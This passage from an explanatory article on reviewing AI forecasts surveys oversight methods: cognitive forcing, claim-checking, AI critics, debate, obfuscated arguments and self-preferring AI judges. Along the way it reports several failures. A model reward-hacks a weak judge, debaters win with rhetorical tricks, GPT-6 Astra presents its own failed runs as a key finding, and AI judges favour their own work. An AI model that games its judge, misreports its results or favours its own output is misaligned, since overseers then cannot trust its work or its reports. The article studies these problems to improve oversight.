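Such a change can make reviewers accept fewer wrong predictions in two ways. It can improve their *discrimination*, which is their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, or it can make them distrust everything. The table uses the earlier example of an AI that makes 1,000 predictions, 600 of them right. (The figures are invented.)

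| Reviewer | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Share of accepted predictions that are right | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 540 | 280 | 66% | 660 |
| More distrustful | 480 | 240 | 67% | 640 |
| Better at discriminating | 510 | 160 | 76% | 750 |

The distrustful reviewer accepts fewer wrong predictions than before but makes more mistakes overall. If a study reports only how often people followed wrong advice, its readers can't tell this reviewer from one who has learned to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

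### Forecasting before seeing the AI's answer

Designers use *cognitive forcing* to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. The versions made people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. People using them followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw a recommendation and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, so an organisation may lose the benefit if it lets reviewers choose their own procedure.

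General distrust could also have produced the main result. But a forecast made in advance gives the reviewer a second number to compare with the AI's, which distrust alone doesn't. If the reviewer wrote 30% for the cold question and the AI gave 7%, the reviewer can look for the fact or assumption behind the difference. If both gave 7%, the reviewer could spend the time on another forecast.

An advance forecast may also protect against deference. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI when they think it knows more than they do. A reviewer who has already written down 30% will at least notice when they give up their own view.

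Reviewers shouldn't automatically average their forecast with the AI's, though. Suppose the true chance is 10%, the AI forecasts 7%, and a reviewer who knows little about colds forecasts 40%, then averages the two to get 23.5%. The error in that average adds about 0.018 to the expected Brier score, about twenty times as much as the AI's error does. Averaging helps when the reviewer is nearly as accurate as the AI or makes different mistakes, and past forecasts can show whether either is true.

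### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer can break a rationale into separate claims and check each against its source, instead of rating it as a whole. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) examined how the effort of checking affects overreliance, in experiments where 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the AI's answer was hard to check without them and the explanation made checking much easier.

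The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment didn't help, perhaps because readers couldn't use them to check the predictions. A paragraph about why someone probably earns a high income doesn't let the reader verify that the person does, whereas a reader can check a highlighted path through a maze by following it to the exit.

A rationale with 212 sources is closer to the unhelpful kind, because few reviewers will open them all. Checking a random sample of its claims is more practical. If a tenth of the claims are false, ten random checks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring an AI to point out the important decisions in its work. For the cold forecast, the AI could list the five claims that would change its 7% estimate most if false, with the passage that supports each.

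Checking claims helps a reviewer find the false ones, but it helps them tell good forecasts from bad only if bad forecasts contain more false claims than good ones. All four obstacles in the cold rationale could be real, and the forecast could still be much too low because the AI overlooked a promising spray.

### Showing both sides and hiding the style

A reviewer could also read the best case for a high probability alongside the best case for a low one, without knowing which is closer to the AI's own prediction. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for and against an answer were worse at telling whether it was correct than people who read no arguments. But the questions tested common sense, and people already knew most of the answers. The debate experiments below suggest that two-sided arguments may be more useful to someone who starts with little idea of the answer.

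To reduce the influence of style, a second AI could rewrite every rationale as a short list of claims in the same format. An organisation that already has ratings could instead correct them for length. In the old forecasting tournament, average ratings had a correlation of .62 with length and .07 with accuracy, while length had a correlation of −.03 with accuracy. If the organisers had subtracted the part of each rating that length predicted, the correlation between the remainder and accuracy would have been

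(.07 + .62 × .03) / √(1 − .62²) ≈ .11

This is a real improvement in discrimination, since subtracting a penalty for length doesn't lower the average rating. But it is only half the .23 that the score fitted to outcomes achieves. Even when length can't sway raters, they still have to decide how much weight to give everything else.

### Fitting a rubric to past outcomes

A *rubric* is a list of features to look for in a rationale, such as a base rate or evidence on both sides. The rater only has to answer narrow questions, such as whether the rationale gives a base rate, and a formula weights and combines the answers. An organisation can fit the weights to its own resolved forecasts, as Karvetski and colleagues did with the tournament's forecasts.

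The difficult part seems to be deciding how much weight to give each feature. Before looking at the data, Karvetski and colleagues predicted whether each of their sixty patterns would go with better or worse forecasts, and more than 90% of the statistically significant correlations went in the predicted direction. Experts therefore knew quite well which features were good signs, but the tournament's raters still weighted them badly, even with a checklist of good practice.

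A fitted rubric needs only one rationale and no track record, so a reviewer could use it on a new forecaster. It improves discrimination mainly by identifying bad forecasts. Its weights come from forecasters who weren't trying to score well on it. An AI trained on the rubric could learn to include every feature it rewards, and the organisation would need newly resolved questions to find out whether the weights still worked.

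### Asking a second AI for criticism

A reviewer who can't find the flaws in a rationale can ask another AI to look for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. One of those studies, from 2022, found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but that the larger models were also better critics.

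Elasky and colleagues tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles with checkable answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they used *consultancy*, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no one objects.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. On a score that counts right and wrong answers equally, the judges improved by 7 to 16 points. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, so the critic made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

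In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often after seeing a critique, and summarised the critic's opinion instead. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which of these problems mattered more, or whether the weaker models were worse overall.

The critic's objections in these tests were easy to verify. A critic can give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can work through it. A critic of the cold forecast could similarly point out that the AI had misreported the ultraviolet trial, which the reviewer could check. If the critic said instead that the AI had been too pessimistic about nasal sprays, the reviewer would only have another opinion to weigh.

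### Debate between two AIs

In *debate*, two equally capable models defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AIs that know more than their judges, by rewarding the winner. They expected a lie to be harder to defend than to expose.

The first successful experiments hid the evidence from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had judges decide questions about a text they hadn't read after hearing from debaters, who quoted short passages from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which one expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

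In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar setup. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters led judges to the correct answer more often, although training or selecting a lone AI for persuasiveness can make it less accurate.

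In both experiments, the debaters could quote a text that contained the answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, also tested AI judges on subjects such as mathematics, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate didn't consistently work better there than letting the judge answer alone, so some of the benefit in the two earlier experiments probably came from the quotations.

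### Newer tests of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The 507 participants judged pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read Claude Opus 4.5's arguments for both sides, and chose again.

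| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |

One statement in each pair was true and people had to choose one, so they couldn't have improved by distrusting everything. The improvement after debate was statistically significant for people and for GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. However, the people who read debates started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so bad luck may have lowered their starting score and made their improvement look larger. With about 100 people in each group, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

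People were more often correct when they were confident after a debate. In a larger sample from the same experiments, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 74% of those given with at least 75% confidence. An organisation could accept confident judgements and send the others for further checks.

Debaters can also win by using rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

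This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. The other side's speeches also came from a version of the debate without tricks, so they didn't use any tricks or respond to the ones used against them. A reply might have weakened the tricks' effect.

Training makes such tricks a greater concern, because a debater that wins with one will use it again. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval rose during training while the share of correct solutions fell. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer.

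At their best, the models trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for those trained without one and 77.3% for models rewarded for correct answers. The critic's larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

But this worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated objections.

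### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when both debaters are skilled and the judge is careful. Suppose one AI presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The other AI can tell that the conclusion is false but can't identify the wrong step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a sound one. In that case, the judge checks the step, finds no error and accepts the false conclusion.

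An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument with a flaw that the opponent can't find. The judge can't solve this problem by distrusting every long argument, because an opponent would also fail to find a flaw in a correct one. The AI that made the argument may not know where the flaw is either, so questioning the AI may not help.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose giving the debaters different jobs. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of those probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, which the prover can break up again, and continues until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

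The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is then about 37%. To defend its conclusion, the prover has to identify a step whose probability is wrong, and it can't do this if it doesn't know where the flaw is.

The proposal comes with a proof that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the honest side has a *stable* argument, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 steps isn't stable. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the chain has a 37% chance of being entirely right, but at 99.9% per step it has a 90% chance, and an estimator could easily confuse 99% with 99.9%. Some true claims may have only unstable arguments like this one, and the proof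 doesn't cover them.

### Whether debate suits forecasts

When people debate a text that the judge can't see, an honest debater can quote the answer from it. Debaters can't do this for a forecast, such as the number of colds in 2040, because the answer isn't known yet. A debate could expose a misreported trial or a missing base rate, but two honest debaters could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the forecast.

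The usual debate format also has the judge choose between two answers. If the question is whether colds will halve, "no" is the better answer whether the chance is 7% or 40%. The debaters could instead argue about whether the chance is above or below 10%, but then a single outcome can't show who was right.

Bowkis and colleagues see a further problem in recombining the parts of a forecast. Debate normally breaks a claim into steps that lead logically to a conclusion, but the parts of a forecast are uncertain and often related. Suppose a spray, a vaccine and cleaner air each have a 10% chance of halving colds. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 27%. If they all depend on the same funding, and succeed or fail together, it is 10%. Debaters could agree on all three 10% figures, and a judge could check each one, but the judge still wouldn't know whether to accept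 27% or 10% as the overall chance.

Some parts also remain matters of judgement, such as how far the result of one trial of ultraviolet light applies to cleaner air in general. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

A developer could test debate on forecasts directly. Judges would give a probability before and after each debate, and the developer would compare the two sets of Brier scores once the questions resolved. Questions about groups of related events would be especially informative, because they would show whether debate helps judges combine their estimates for the individual events. Until someone runs this test, the results on mathematics and detective stories are weak evidence about a forecast for 2040. A debate on such a forecast is probably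 most useful for producing specific objections that the reviewer can check.

### AI raters that prefer their own work

Organisations increasingly use AIs as judges because people can't read everything that AIs write. An AI judge may be biased towards its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When the models compared their own output with better work by people, they preferred their own.

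The human grades are important here because an AI that prefers its own work might be right that the work is better. Its preference counts as bias only if someone has measured quality in another way. For forecasts, outcomes can provide that measure. If an AI judge picks its own forecasts over another forecaster's 70% of the time, but its own have the better Brier score only half the time, it is favouring itself.

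An AI that grades its own work may also repeat the mistake it made while doing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but let them write too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge with the same misunderstanding would probably find the analysis convincing.

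Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it. Removing the author's name may not reduce this preference either, because models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, according to Bowkis and colleagues.

An organisation can use a judge from a different developer, or several judges, but this helps only if their mistakes differ. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Juries that discussed the answers never beat their strongest member alone.

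Carro and colleagues found that when seven AI judges based on different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though this decline could be due to chance. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than mistaken ones.
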